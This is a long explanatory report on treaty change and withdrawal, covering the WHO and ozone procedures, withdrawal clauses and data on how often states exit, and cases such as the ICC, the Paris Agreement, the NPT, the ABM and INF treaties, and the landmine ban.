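| 2014 only | 4 | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

The last four states had refused the shorter deadlines of 2022, so the old ones still applied to them. The 2024 package was due to bind them on 19 September 2026 unless they rejected it, as the Netherlands had already done. Any of the four that accepted it would be bound by the 2024 changes but not those of 2022, which would create a fourth version of the regulations.

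The practical gap between these versions is smaller than it looks in the table. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, at least nine states will not have accepted that category. But they have all accepted the older category, the "public health emergency of international concern", and the duty to report outbreaks. Every party is also free to follow or ignore WHO's advice, whether or not it accepted the package.

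The opt-out did not keep the United States in WHO. The country had announced its departure in January 2025, six months before rejecting the amendments, and HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the withdrawal was complete on 22 January 2026. Just Security, a website on law and policy, reported soon afterwards that WHO had yet to decide whether the exit was valid, because the United States had not paid its dues. The government rejected the 2024 amendments separately because, according to HHS, leaving WHO would not have blocked them.

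### Ozone: majority decisions that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, distinguishes between two kinds of change. An adjustment tightens the timetable for a chemical that the protocol already controls. It binds every party, with no opt-out, six months after the depositary gives notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

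The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. In 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, by ten years for both rich and poor countries.

The two kinds of change can be compared directly because the same governments adopted both at the London meeting of June 1990. The adjustments became binding on all parties in March 1991, after about eight months. The amendment, which added new chemicals and a fund for developing countries, needed 20 ratifications and entered into force in August 1992, after about 25 months. Even then it bound only the states that had ratified it. The parties did not all ratify the four amendments of the 1990s until 2014. The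 Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do little harm to ozone. More than 160 of the 198 parties have ratified it, including the United States in 2022.

Several features made it safer for states to give up their individual opt-outs. Governments knew which chemicals a majority could regulate more tightly, because adjustments cannot add new ones. The 1987 text also protected the large users by requiring an adjustment to win two-thirds of the votes, cast by states that together accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing and industrial countries, so that neither group could impose a timetable on the other. The parties must try to reach consensus first, and they have never had to vote on an adjustment.

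Developing countries got an extra ten years to meet the original limits, and the fund created in 1990 has since approved more than 4 billion dollars to help them change their industries. If a developing country cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived, it may notify the other parties, who then decide what to do and may not use the non-compliance procedure against it in the meantime. The parties can also exempt essential uses, as they did for CFCs in asthma inhalers. These provisions gave governments that had trouble complying an alternative to seeking an opt-out.

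Leaving would also have been expensive, and no party has ever done so. The protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, so a country that left would have lost its lawful suppliers and customers among the members. Meanwhile, chemical companies were developing substitutes they wanted to sell.

A binding decision does not guarantee compliance. Scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen after 2012, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the finding became public and China increased its inspections. National courts may also decline to enforce such decisions. In 2006 a US appeals court held that the parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law it could enforce against the US government.

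### What separates the three cases

| Change | Time from adoption to legal effect | Whom it bound at first | Members lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | About 6 months | All but four objectors | Iceland in 1992, Japan in 2019 |
| Health amendments, 2024 | Almost 16 months | 182 of 196 parties | None from the regulations |
| Ozone adjustments, 1990 | About 8 months | All parties | None |
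| Ozone amendment, 1990 | About 25 months | Only states that ratified it | None |

Ratification was the slowest method, and the London meeting is good evidence that the procedure itself caused the delay. Majority decisions, used for the ozone adjustments, were no faster than treating silence as consent, used for the whaling moratorium. The moratorium became binding sooner, even though the whaling commission had postponed its first season. The advantage of the ozone method was that it bound every party.

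However, the number of states a change covers can be misleading. The whaling moratorium bound nearly every member from the start, but its three lasting objectors took a large share of the world's whales. The few refusals in health matter less because most of the 2024 package concerns cooperation and funding. One country's refusal doesn't release the others from anything they promised it in return.

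The loss of members is harder to attribute to the procedures. Members of the whaling commission disagreed about whether anyone should hunt whales for profit, while parties to the ozone protocol mostly disagreed about dates and money. A fund can settle a dispute about money, but it would not have persuaded Japan that whaling was wrong. Negotiators may also accept majority decisions only where they expect few serious conflicts. If so, the ozone treaty's procedure helped it succeed, but states accepted that procedure partly because they already expected little conflict. The whaling commission probably could not have kept Norway as a member by removing its right to object.

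Some newer fishing treaties are designed to keep the opt-out while making it harder to abuse. Under the convention that set up the South Pacific fisheries organisation, in force since 2012, a member may object to a decision only on the grounds that it discriminates unjustifiably or conflicts with the convention or other international law. The member must also adopt an alternative measure with equivalent effect, and a panel of experts reviews the objection. In 2013 such a panel agreed with Russia that a decision on jack mackerel had discriminated against it. An objecting state therefore has to prove its case to the others and still do its share of the conservation, a burden similar to the one that trade rules place on a country seeking emergency protection.

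## How do withdrawal clauses work, and how often do states use them?

A state that needs more relief than an objection or an escape clause provides can leave the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must normally leave the whole treaty, not just the articles it dislikes. As Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties*, a state that withdraws publicly gives up its vote, its seats on the treaty's committees and the benefit of its partners' compliance, all of which it could keep by cheating in secret. But withdrawal is lawful, so its former partners cannot use the treaty's penalties against it for what it does after leaving.

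### What a withdrawal clause contains

The drafting guides that the UN and other organisations publish contain many versions of the clause. Helfer sorts them into five types. A state may leave:

- at any time, which Huikuri (2023) illustrates with the International Monetary Fund;
- only after a set number of years, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, which bars exit for the first three;
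- only at set intervals, as under many International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions, which open a one-year window every ten years;
- only on one occasion, such as a particular date or event (the fishing treaty might release its members only if a survey finds that the stock has collapsed);
- automatically, when it joins a later treaty on the same subject.

A few treaties rule out exit. Under a 1934 treaty, Cuba cannot end the American lease of Guantánamo Bay unless the United States agrees or abandons the base.

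Many treaties have no withdrawal clause. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found that 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties had one. Almost all the human rights agreements did, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The human rights covenant that North Korea tried to leave is an exception, as it has no withdrawal clause. Most of the sampled treaties were between two states, and Helfer suspects that withdrawal clauses are more common in multilateral treaties.

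Most clauses require notice, usually of six or twelve months. Each of the two states that share a fishery gains 10 million dollars a year from the other's restraint and spends 4 million on its own. A state that could leave overnight would gain 10 million without spending the 4 million for one season, while its neighbour changed its rules, and nothing after that. A government that expected to lose office within the year might accept that. With twelve months' notice, the neighbour can lift its own limit on the day the exit takes effect, so the leaving state never benefits from its neighbour's restraint without limiting its own catch. A state whose restraint has come to cost 12 million a year will still leave, after losing 2 million during the notice year. Notice thus removes the gain from a surprise exit at a modest cost to a state in real difficulty, though each extra year of notice adds to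 that cost.

Koremenos and Nau found that treaties had longer notice periods when they dealt with an enforcement problem, in which each state does best by cheating while the others comply. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that long notice should also attract members, because a state considering joining knows that its partners cannot leave suddenly.

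A waiting period, during which no state may give notice of withdrawal, is meant to keep states cooperating long enough to recover what they spend at the start. Suppose a state spends $6 million on scrapping fishing boats and earns back $2 million a year as fish stocks recover. It needs three years of cooperation to break even. If no state may give notice for the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, the state can count on four years. Koremenos and Nau found longer waiting periods where there was a commitment problem, meaning that a government wants to stop itself or its successors from abandoning a policy before its benefits arrive. However, a state that suffers a disaster in the first year has no lawful way to leave, and may stop complying.

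Few withdrawal clauses require a state to give reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception, although they usually let the departing state judge whether its reasons meet the treaty's conditions. A typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs that includes a date. The ILO asks governments for an explanation even though its conventions do not require one, and it often gets one. Other members cannot block an exit by knowing the reasons for it, but they can learn what they might offer to persuade the state to stay.

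Leaving a treaty ends a state's future duties but does not excuse earlier violations. Under some treaties, certain duties also continue after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after exit. Italy left in 2016, and the next year a British oil company, Rockhopper, brought a claim under the treaty because Italy had refused it permission to drill offshore. Arbitrators awarded the company about 190 million euros in 2022, though a review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to Italy's exit. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the victims of war, prevent states from leaving when they would be most tempted to do so. If a state gives notice while it is fighting a war, the notice takes effect only after peace and the release of prisoners.

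### How often states leave, and why

Withdrawal is more common than legal scholars used to assume. Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 (his later chapter gives 1,546), compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty every ten days on average. Yet of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost any members, and a few of those had lost many.

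The exits that attract most attention are protests against a rule or an institution. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries left human rights treaties or complaints procedures after international bodies interpreted the treaties in ways that made executions almost impossible. Trinidad and Tobago, one of the three, left the optional protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and immediately rejoined with a reservation barring complaints from death-row prisoners, which the Human Rights Committee later refused to apply. Iceland had more success when it left the international whaling convention and rejoined with a reservation.

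Other states leave, or threaten to leave, as a way to bargain. The United States left the ILO in 1977 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 1984. It withdrew its funding from both, and rejoined them after they changed. In 1965 it gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which capped the compensation airlines owed to injured passengers. It revoked the notice in 1966, just before it was due to take effect, once airlines had accepted a higher cap.

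Helfer's third category is forced exit, in which other states make withdrawal from one treaty a condition of membership in another. In the 2000s the European Union told countries seeking membership to end their investment treaties with the United States. It later settled for removing the provisions that conflicted with EU law, so these countries were pressed to withdraw but in the end did not have to.

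The last reason for withdrawal is that a newer treaty replaces the old one. When a state ratifies a revised labour convention, it may automatically leave the earlier version. Its obligations are then more up to date and no weaker. These exits often come in groups, as states move to the new text together.

Treaty registers rarely record why a state withdrew, so nobody knows how many exits belong in each category. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) gives a partial answer from UN records for 1945 to 2010. Most of the 1,430 withdrawals were coordinated in some way, while 572 were unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound. By this count, unilateral withdrawals, the contentious kind, happened about nine times a year.

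### Does one exit harm later cooperation?

Theorists disagree about the effects of a withdrawal. It may have no effect of its own if the state's interests had already changed and cooperation was failing anyway. Or it may give the state a reputation for unreliability among all other governments. Schmidt proposes that withdrawal harms relations mainly with the treaty's other members, because they experience the broken commitment and are harmed by it.

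To test this, Schmidt took the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally. Schmidt measured another state's cooperation with the departing state by counting, for each year, the treaties it ratified that the departing state had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties to which the United States already belonged, so its score towards the United States that year was four. Schmidt then matched the treaty's remaining members with similar states outside the treaty, taking account of trade, power, democracy and past cooperation with the departing state, and compared how the two groups' scores changed after the exit.

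Over the seven years from the exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than the outsiders did. The outsiders' behaviour did not change noticeably, which counts against the idea of a general reputation. If the withdrawal only reflected relations that were already getting worse, the members' scores should have fallen before the exit, but they did not. The effect was larger when a major power left, and exits from economic and security treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects more than exits from human rights and environmental treaties did.

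The effect is real but small. A typical treaty in the data had about 25 members, which together would otherwise have made 368 such ratifications over the seven years. They made about 29 fewer, or roughly one fewer each. The measure is also indirect, since a government that ratifies a treaty with a hundred parties seldom does so with one particular party in mind. But the data include many trivial exits, which probably hide a larger effect from serious ones.

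France's withdrawal in 1966 from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces shows how leaving a treaty can cause resentment. When President Charles de Gaulle told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops had to leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. President Lyndon Johnson had ordered his officials to avoid reprisals, but some American and West German officials still pressed for terms that would punish France. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France until 1970, and the number returned to normal by 1972.

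An exit can also prompt the remaining members to reform the treaty. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that they do this to keep cooperation going, while their damaged relations with the departing state hinder negotiations elsewhere. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examined how long international organisations survived between 1815 and 2014. One member's departure generally did not make an organisation more likely to die, but the risk rose with the share of members that left. The departure of a dominant regional power was associated with survival, and many such powers came back, often after reforms. Dominant powers may belong to organisations that were already stronger, so this does not show that their departure helped.

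Leaving a treaty seems to lower public support for it at home, but there is little sign that it does so abroad. Survey experiments described in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) found that Americans and Argentines told that their own country might leave the Paris Agreement supported it less. Among Republicans surveyed again after the American withdrawal in January 2025, support was 9.3 percentage points lower than before. News of the American exit had no meaningful effect on Argentine support. The drop in support at home suggests that a government's exit makes it harder for that country to return.

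### Leaving the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute lets a state give notice of withdrawal at any time, without giving reasons. Under Article 127, the withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice, unless the state chooses a later date. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. South Africa and The Gambia gave notice in 2016 but revoked it within months. South Africa did so after a court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval, and The Gambia did so after its president lost an election.

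Hungary came closer to leaving the International Criminal Court. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal in April 2025, during a visit by the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted Hungary to arrest. Hungary gave formal notice that June. Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, stopped the process in May 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*). Hungary formally revoked its notice on 29 May, four days before it would have taken effect (ABC Color, *La CPI celebra que Hungría frene su salida del tribunal*, 2026). The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, and the one-year notice period gave Hungarian voters a chance to change the government first.

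Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November 2026 that it was withdrawing from the International Criminal Court, and the withdrawal takes effect on 20 November 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.506.2026.TREATIES-XVIII.10 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The court had asked Tajikistan to arrest the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, when he visited in October 2025. Tajikistan did not, and on 19 March 2026 the judges found it in breach and referred the matter to the court's members, Trend's *Tajikistan notifies UN of ICC withdrawal, effective November 20, 2027* (2026) reports. Putin was visiting Tajikistan again on the day it gave notice, according to Meduza's *On day of Putin’s visit, Tajikistan notifies UN of withdrawal* (2026).

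Legally, leaving gives Tajikistan little relief in this dispute. Under Article 127, a state that leaves is still bound by the duties it acquired as a member, including paying any dues it owes. It must also keep cooperating with investigations and proceedings that began before its exit took effect, and the court may continue with any matter it was already considering. The case against Putin began in 2023, so Tajikistan will still have a duty to arrest him after it leaves.

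Whether a former member honours such duties depends on its politics. The Philippines left the court in 2019. In March 2025, after its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, had fallen out with his successor, the country arrested him and sent him to The Hague over killings that allegedly took place while it was still a member. The government explained the arrest as cooperation with Interpol, the international police organisation, not as a duty to the court.

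Other governments have announced that they will leave the International Criminal Court. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger declared in September 2025 that they were withdrawing immediately, although Article 127 of the Rome Statute requires a year's notice. In July 2026, Venezuela accused the court of geographical bias and said that it was leaving (Euronews, *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból*, 2026). An announcement has no legal effect by itself, because the year starts only when the UN Secretary-General receives formal notice.

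### The United States and the climate treaties

The Paris Agreement's three-year wait before a state can give notice of withdrawal delayed the first American exit but not the second. Trump announced the first on 1 June 2017. Because the agreement had entered into force on 4 November 2016, the United States could not give notice until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost. Joe Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021, after an absence of 107 days. The three-year wait had expired by Trump's second term, so the United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and ceased to be a party on 27 January 2026. The first withdrawal took 41 months from announcement to effect, and the second took about 12.

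The delay before withdrawal took effect did more to keep the United States in the Paris Agreement than to keep it cooperating. Trump said in 2017 that the country would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, which has no penalty for doing so. Still, because of the delay, Biden only had to reverse an exit that was a few months old.

In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. No party had ever left the convention. Withdrawal requires a year's notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027. This exit may be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement alone, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. A later president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be enough.

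### What a count of exits can show about a trend

Despite these cases, Helfer's data show no increase over the last fifty years in the rate at which states leave treaties. The number of exits rose after 1945, but so did the number of states and treaties. Helfer divided the exits in each five-year period by all the ratifications made since 1945, and the result was between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent in ten of the twelve periods. The level of any such rate depends heavily on the records used. Schmidt's data contain 74,255 ratifications, more than twice Helfer's total, although they cover only six more years and a similar number of exits. Total exits come to 4.8 per cent of ratifications in Helfer's data and 1.9 per cent in Schmidt's.

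Older treaties are more likely to have lost a member. Of the treaties from 1945–49, 14 per cent had lost at least one by the end of 2004. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but older treaties have also had more time to lose members. By 2004, a treaty from 1946 had existed for 58 years and a treaty from 2003 for one year, so a fair test would compare treaties at the same age.

Counts of withdrawals also depend on what they exclude. Helfer left out threats to leave and notices that states revoked in time. South Africa, Burundi, The Gambia, the Philippines, Hungary and Tajikistan have given notice under the Rome Statute since 2016, and his rule would exclude three of those six notices. As Schmidt points out, states that stop complying without giving notice are not counted either.

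Finally, a count gives every exit the same weight. Leaving an obsolete labour convention adds one to the total, and so will the United States' departure from the climate convention. The order of January 2026 covered 66 international organisations, more than twice the average number of exits per year that Helfer recorded worldwide, but it was one government's decision, and many of those bodies do not rest on a treaty that a state can formally leave. Helfer's figures stop in 2004 and Schmidt's in 2010, so neither can show whether exits have become more common since. Schmidt stopped there because treaties often reach the UN's records long after states conclude them, so even a new count would probably miss some of the most recent years.

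## What happened to weapons treaties when members felt threatened?

Arms control treaties usually require a departing state to give its reasons but let it judge those reasons itself. This rule faces its hardest test when a government comes to believe that keeping a limit on its weapons is more dangerous than dropping it.

### The supreme-interests clause

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other parties to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the party must describe those events in its notice (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Several later treaties copied this supreme-interests clause, with different notice periods.

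| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None required | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | The US government, which informs the others |
| NPT, 1968 | Supreme interests | Three months | All parties and the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Supreme interests | Six months | The other party |
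| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Supreme interests | Six months | The other party |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Any, with a full explanation | Six months, or longer during a war | All parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council |
| New START, 2010 | Supreme interests | Three months | The other party |

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, trace the wording of the treaty's withdrawal clause to the 1963 Moscow talks on a partial nuclear test ban. Bunn later helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union. The British and American draft of the test ban listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a breach by another party or dangerous tests by a state outside the treaty. American negotiators thought some senators might insist on a right to resume testing if China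 began. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general formula that did not hint at China. The compromise referred to "extraordinary events" and dropped a proposed conference where the parties would have assessed the situation together.

In 1968 the negotiators of the NPT added requirements that a withdrawing state give its reasons and notify the Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the other parties and the Council may judge whether those reasons are good enough. During the negotiations, Egypt had said that states should not have absolute discretion to withdraw. Brazil asked for more grounds for withdrawal but got little support.

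In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Kirgis (2003) reads the same article as leaving the decision to each party. Customary law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the treaty provides no way to check whether it has. The United States moved towards this view in 2005, when it spoke of a "sovereign right" to withdraw.

The words "if it decides" support Kirgis's reading. Other governments can call a state's reasons inadequate, but nothing in the NPT lets them stop it from leaving. The UN Charter lets the Security Council impose sanctions when it finds a threat to peace, even if the withdrawal was lawful, though any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the decision. Unlike trade law, the NPT has no panel that can check a government's claim of an emergency.

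### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) soon found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency demanded a special inspection of further sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty.

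North Korea justified its announced withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and bias among the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev find neither reason adequate. The two allies had held such exercises many times, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. A complaint about inspectors, even a justified one, was hardly an extraordinary event that endangered the country.

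The notice period gave other governments time to respond. In May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply with its inspection agreement. American diplomats then persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to a United Nations account. A 1994 deal with the United States restrained the country's plutonium production for several years. But the notice had also been a useful bargaining tool for North Korea, and "suspending" it left open whether the country could later resume the notice period with only one day left.

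On 10 January 2003, weeks after expelling the inspectors, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, so its exit could take effect the next day. In its statement, KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), North Korea accused the United States of singling it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack and said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons.

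Kirgis thought that skipping the notice did not necessarily invalidate the exit, because the treaty treats notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. A state that could show harm might claim reparation. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reports that Japan told reporters in April it still considered North Korea bound. The more common view, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, was that the exit took effect after three months. The treaty's three depositary governments issued no ruling.

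In April 2003, China and Russia blocked even a Security Council statement on North Korea, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that month. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* argues that the Council's earlier silence sent a dangerous message to other states considering withdrawal, and that the Council should be ready to act if others withdraw.

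Iran may be the next case. Joyner (2012) asked whether it could lawfully leave the NPT unilaterally. In September 2026, 130 members of its parliament called for withdrawal under Article X, citing the killing of nuclear scientists and attacks on nuclear facilities that were open to international inspectors (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). Attacks on inspected nuclear sites are much closer to the treaty's subject than a routine military exercise, so Iran could meet the clause's wording more easily than North Korea did. In October 2026 Iran was still a party, and its foreign ministry said it would observe the treaty for as long as it remained one, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*.

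### The United States leaves two missile treaties

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defence against ballistic missiles. The negotiators expected limits on defences to help slow the race in offensive weapons, since neither side would need extra missiles to overwhelm the other's shield. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) and a protocol signed two years later allowed each side one site with up to 100 interceptors. Neither could test defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

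President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In its note, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States invoked the supreme-interests clause and said it had to develop, test and deploy missile defences. It cited the danger from other states and groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction, not any breach by Russia. *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) recounts Bush's earlier argument that a treaty that stopped the United States from addressing present threats could not serve its interests or world peace.

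Russia called the decision a mistake but did not break off cooperation. On 24 May 2002, during the notice period, the two governments signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. But the day after the American exit, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. That treaty had been only partly ratified and had never entered into force.

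The Russian law approving START II, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), had named an American exit from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave START II. Russia had thus specified in advance which event would justify its withdrawal, as the British and American draft of 1963 had tried to do for all parties. The warning did not deter the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty, but it did make the consequence clear.

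The INF Treaty ended in a dispute about cheating. It had eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile and pressed it from 2013 to comply, but Russia denied any violation. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations, and Russia suspended its own in return. The treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

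The withdrawal clause in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text* does not mention suspension. The United States relied instead on the general law of treaties, which lets a state suspend a two-party treaty if its partner commits a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. Suspension removed most of the value of the six-month notice period, because neither side was observing the treaty as a binding limit during that time. NATO nevertheless described the six months as a final opportunity for Russia to comply, in a statement that the Pentagon quoted.

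The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, so its preparations must have begun earlier. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but it dropped this limit in August 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia exits nuclear treaty with U.S* (2025). China had never been a party and had built up a large force of missiles in the range the treaty banned. This gave American officials a second reason to want the treaty gone, so better compliance by Russia might not have saved it.

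### Treaties with an end date

New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the parties extended it by five years, the only extension the treaty text allows (NTI, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*).

Russia stopped inspections of its sites in August 2022 and announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending New START, citing American support for Ukraine. It said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty has no suspension clause, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Formal withdrawal would have ended the treaty after three months. Suspension let Russia escape inspections while the United States remained under the limits, though the United States soon withheld its own data in response.

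According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia proposed in September 2025 that both countries observe the main limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used. The Russian state news agency TASS points out that the treaty never counted stored warheads, which either country can put on its missiles fairly quickly. The end of the limits therefore left each country little time to prepare for the other deploying those warheads.

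The Washington Naval Treaty gave its members much more warning. In 1922 five powers agreed to stop competing in capital ships, mainly battleships. The text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) set a ceiling of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the members had to scrap many ships they owned or were building.

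The treaty allowed some flexibility. A member could call a conference to reconsider the terms if it thought changed circumstances affected its naval security. The United States also had to arrange a conference after eight years to take account of new technology. A member at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting stopped, if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. If the other members then failed to agree on temporary changes, they could suspend theirs too.

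Japan wanted a larger fleet in the 1930s. In talks in 1934 it asked for the same ceiling as Britain and the United States, and they refused. Time magazine reported that Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the first possible date, 31 December 1936. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one member ended it for all five. Japan therefore also lost a promise it valued, that the United States and Britain would not fortify many of their Pacific islands.

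The two-year notice period was long, but a battleship took even longer to build. Japan began building the Yamato, which was nearly twice the permitted size, in November 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941. The notice did not preserve the treaty, but it let Japan's rivals see the end of the limits coming, and they had years to order ships of their own.

### The landmine ban and Russia's neighbours

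Parties to the 1997 landmine ban, often called the Ottawa Treaty, promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, although they can request more time for clearance. The treaty text, published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), prohibits all reservations and has no provision for suspension.

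A member may leave for any reason but must explain it in full. Its exit takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict when that period ends, it must wait until the conflict is over. The Geneva Conventions have a similar rule.

The mine ban worked well for more than two decades. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but even large countries outside the treaty mostly avoided using mines for years.

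Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led several of its neighbours to reconsider the landmine ban. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, because the military threat to countries bordering Russia and its ally Belarus had grown significantly. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament complained that the enemy was not bound by any conventions, TRT World reported. Finland, which has by far the longest border with Russia of any NATO member, announced in April that it would leave too.

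The encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty* dates the three Baltic withdrawals to December 2025 and Finland's to January 2026. Poland's took effect on 20 February 2026. After these five withdrawals, the treaty has 162 parties.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the ban, objected that leaving the treaty would endanger the countries' own people and align their governments with others that wanted to weaken international rules. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84 per cent of them were civilians. The departing governments replied that they would still follow the laws of war and protect civilians.

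Their plans have since grown more concrete. In March 2025 Estonia said it had no plans to use the mines, and Latvia said only that it could produce them and that any purchase would depend on military need. By October 2026 Finland planned to acquire a million mines, according to Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026), which warns of civilian casualties. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Poland and Finland planned to produce millions.

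Ukraine could not leave the mine ban treaty as its neighbours did, because a withdrawal notice given during the war would not have taken effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty while the fighting lasted. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's extensive use of mines since 2014 had given the aggressor an unfair advantage. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

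The objectors have the better legal argument. Ukraine can hardly claim an unforeseen change of circumstances, because the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and includes a special rule for members at war, so its drafters clearly foresaw war. Ukraine also cannot cite a Russian breach, as the United States did with the INF Treaty, because Russia is not a party to the mine ban. Ukraine's position is still easy to understand, because the treaty required it to fight without a weapon that its invader was using on a huge scale.

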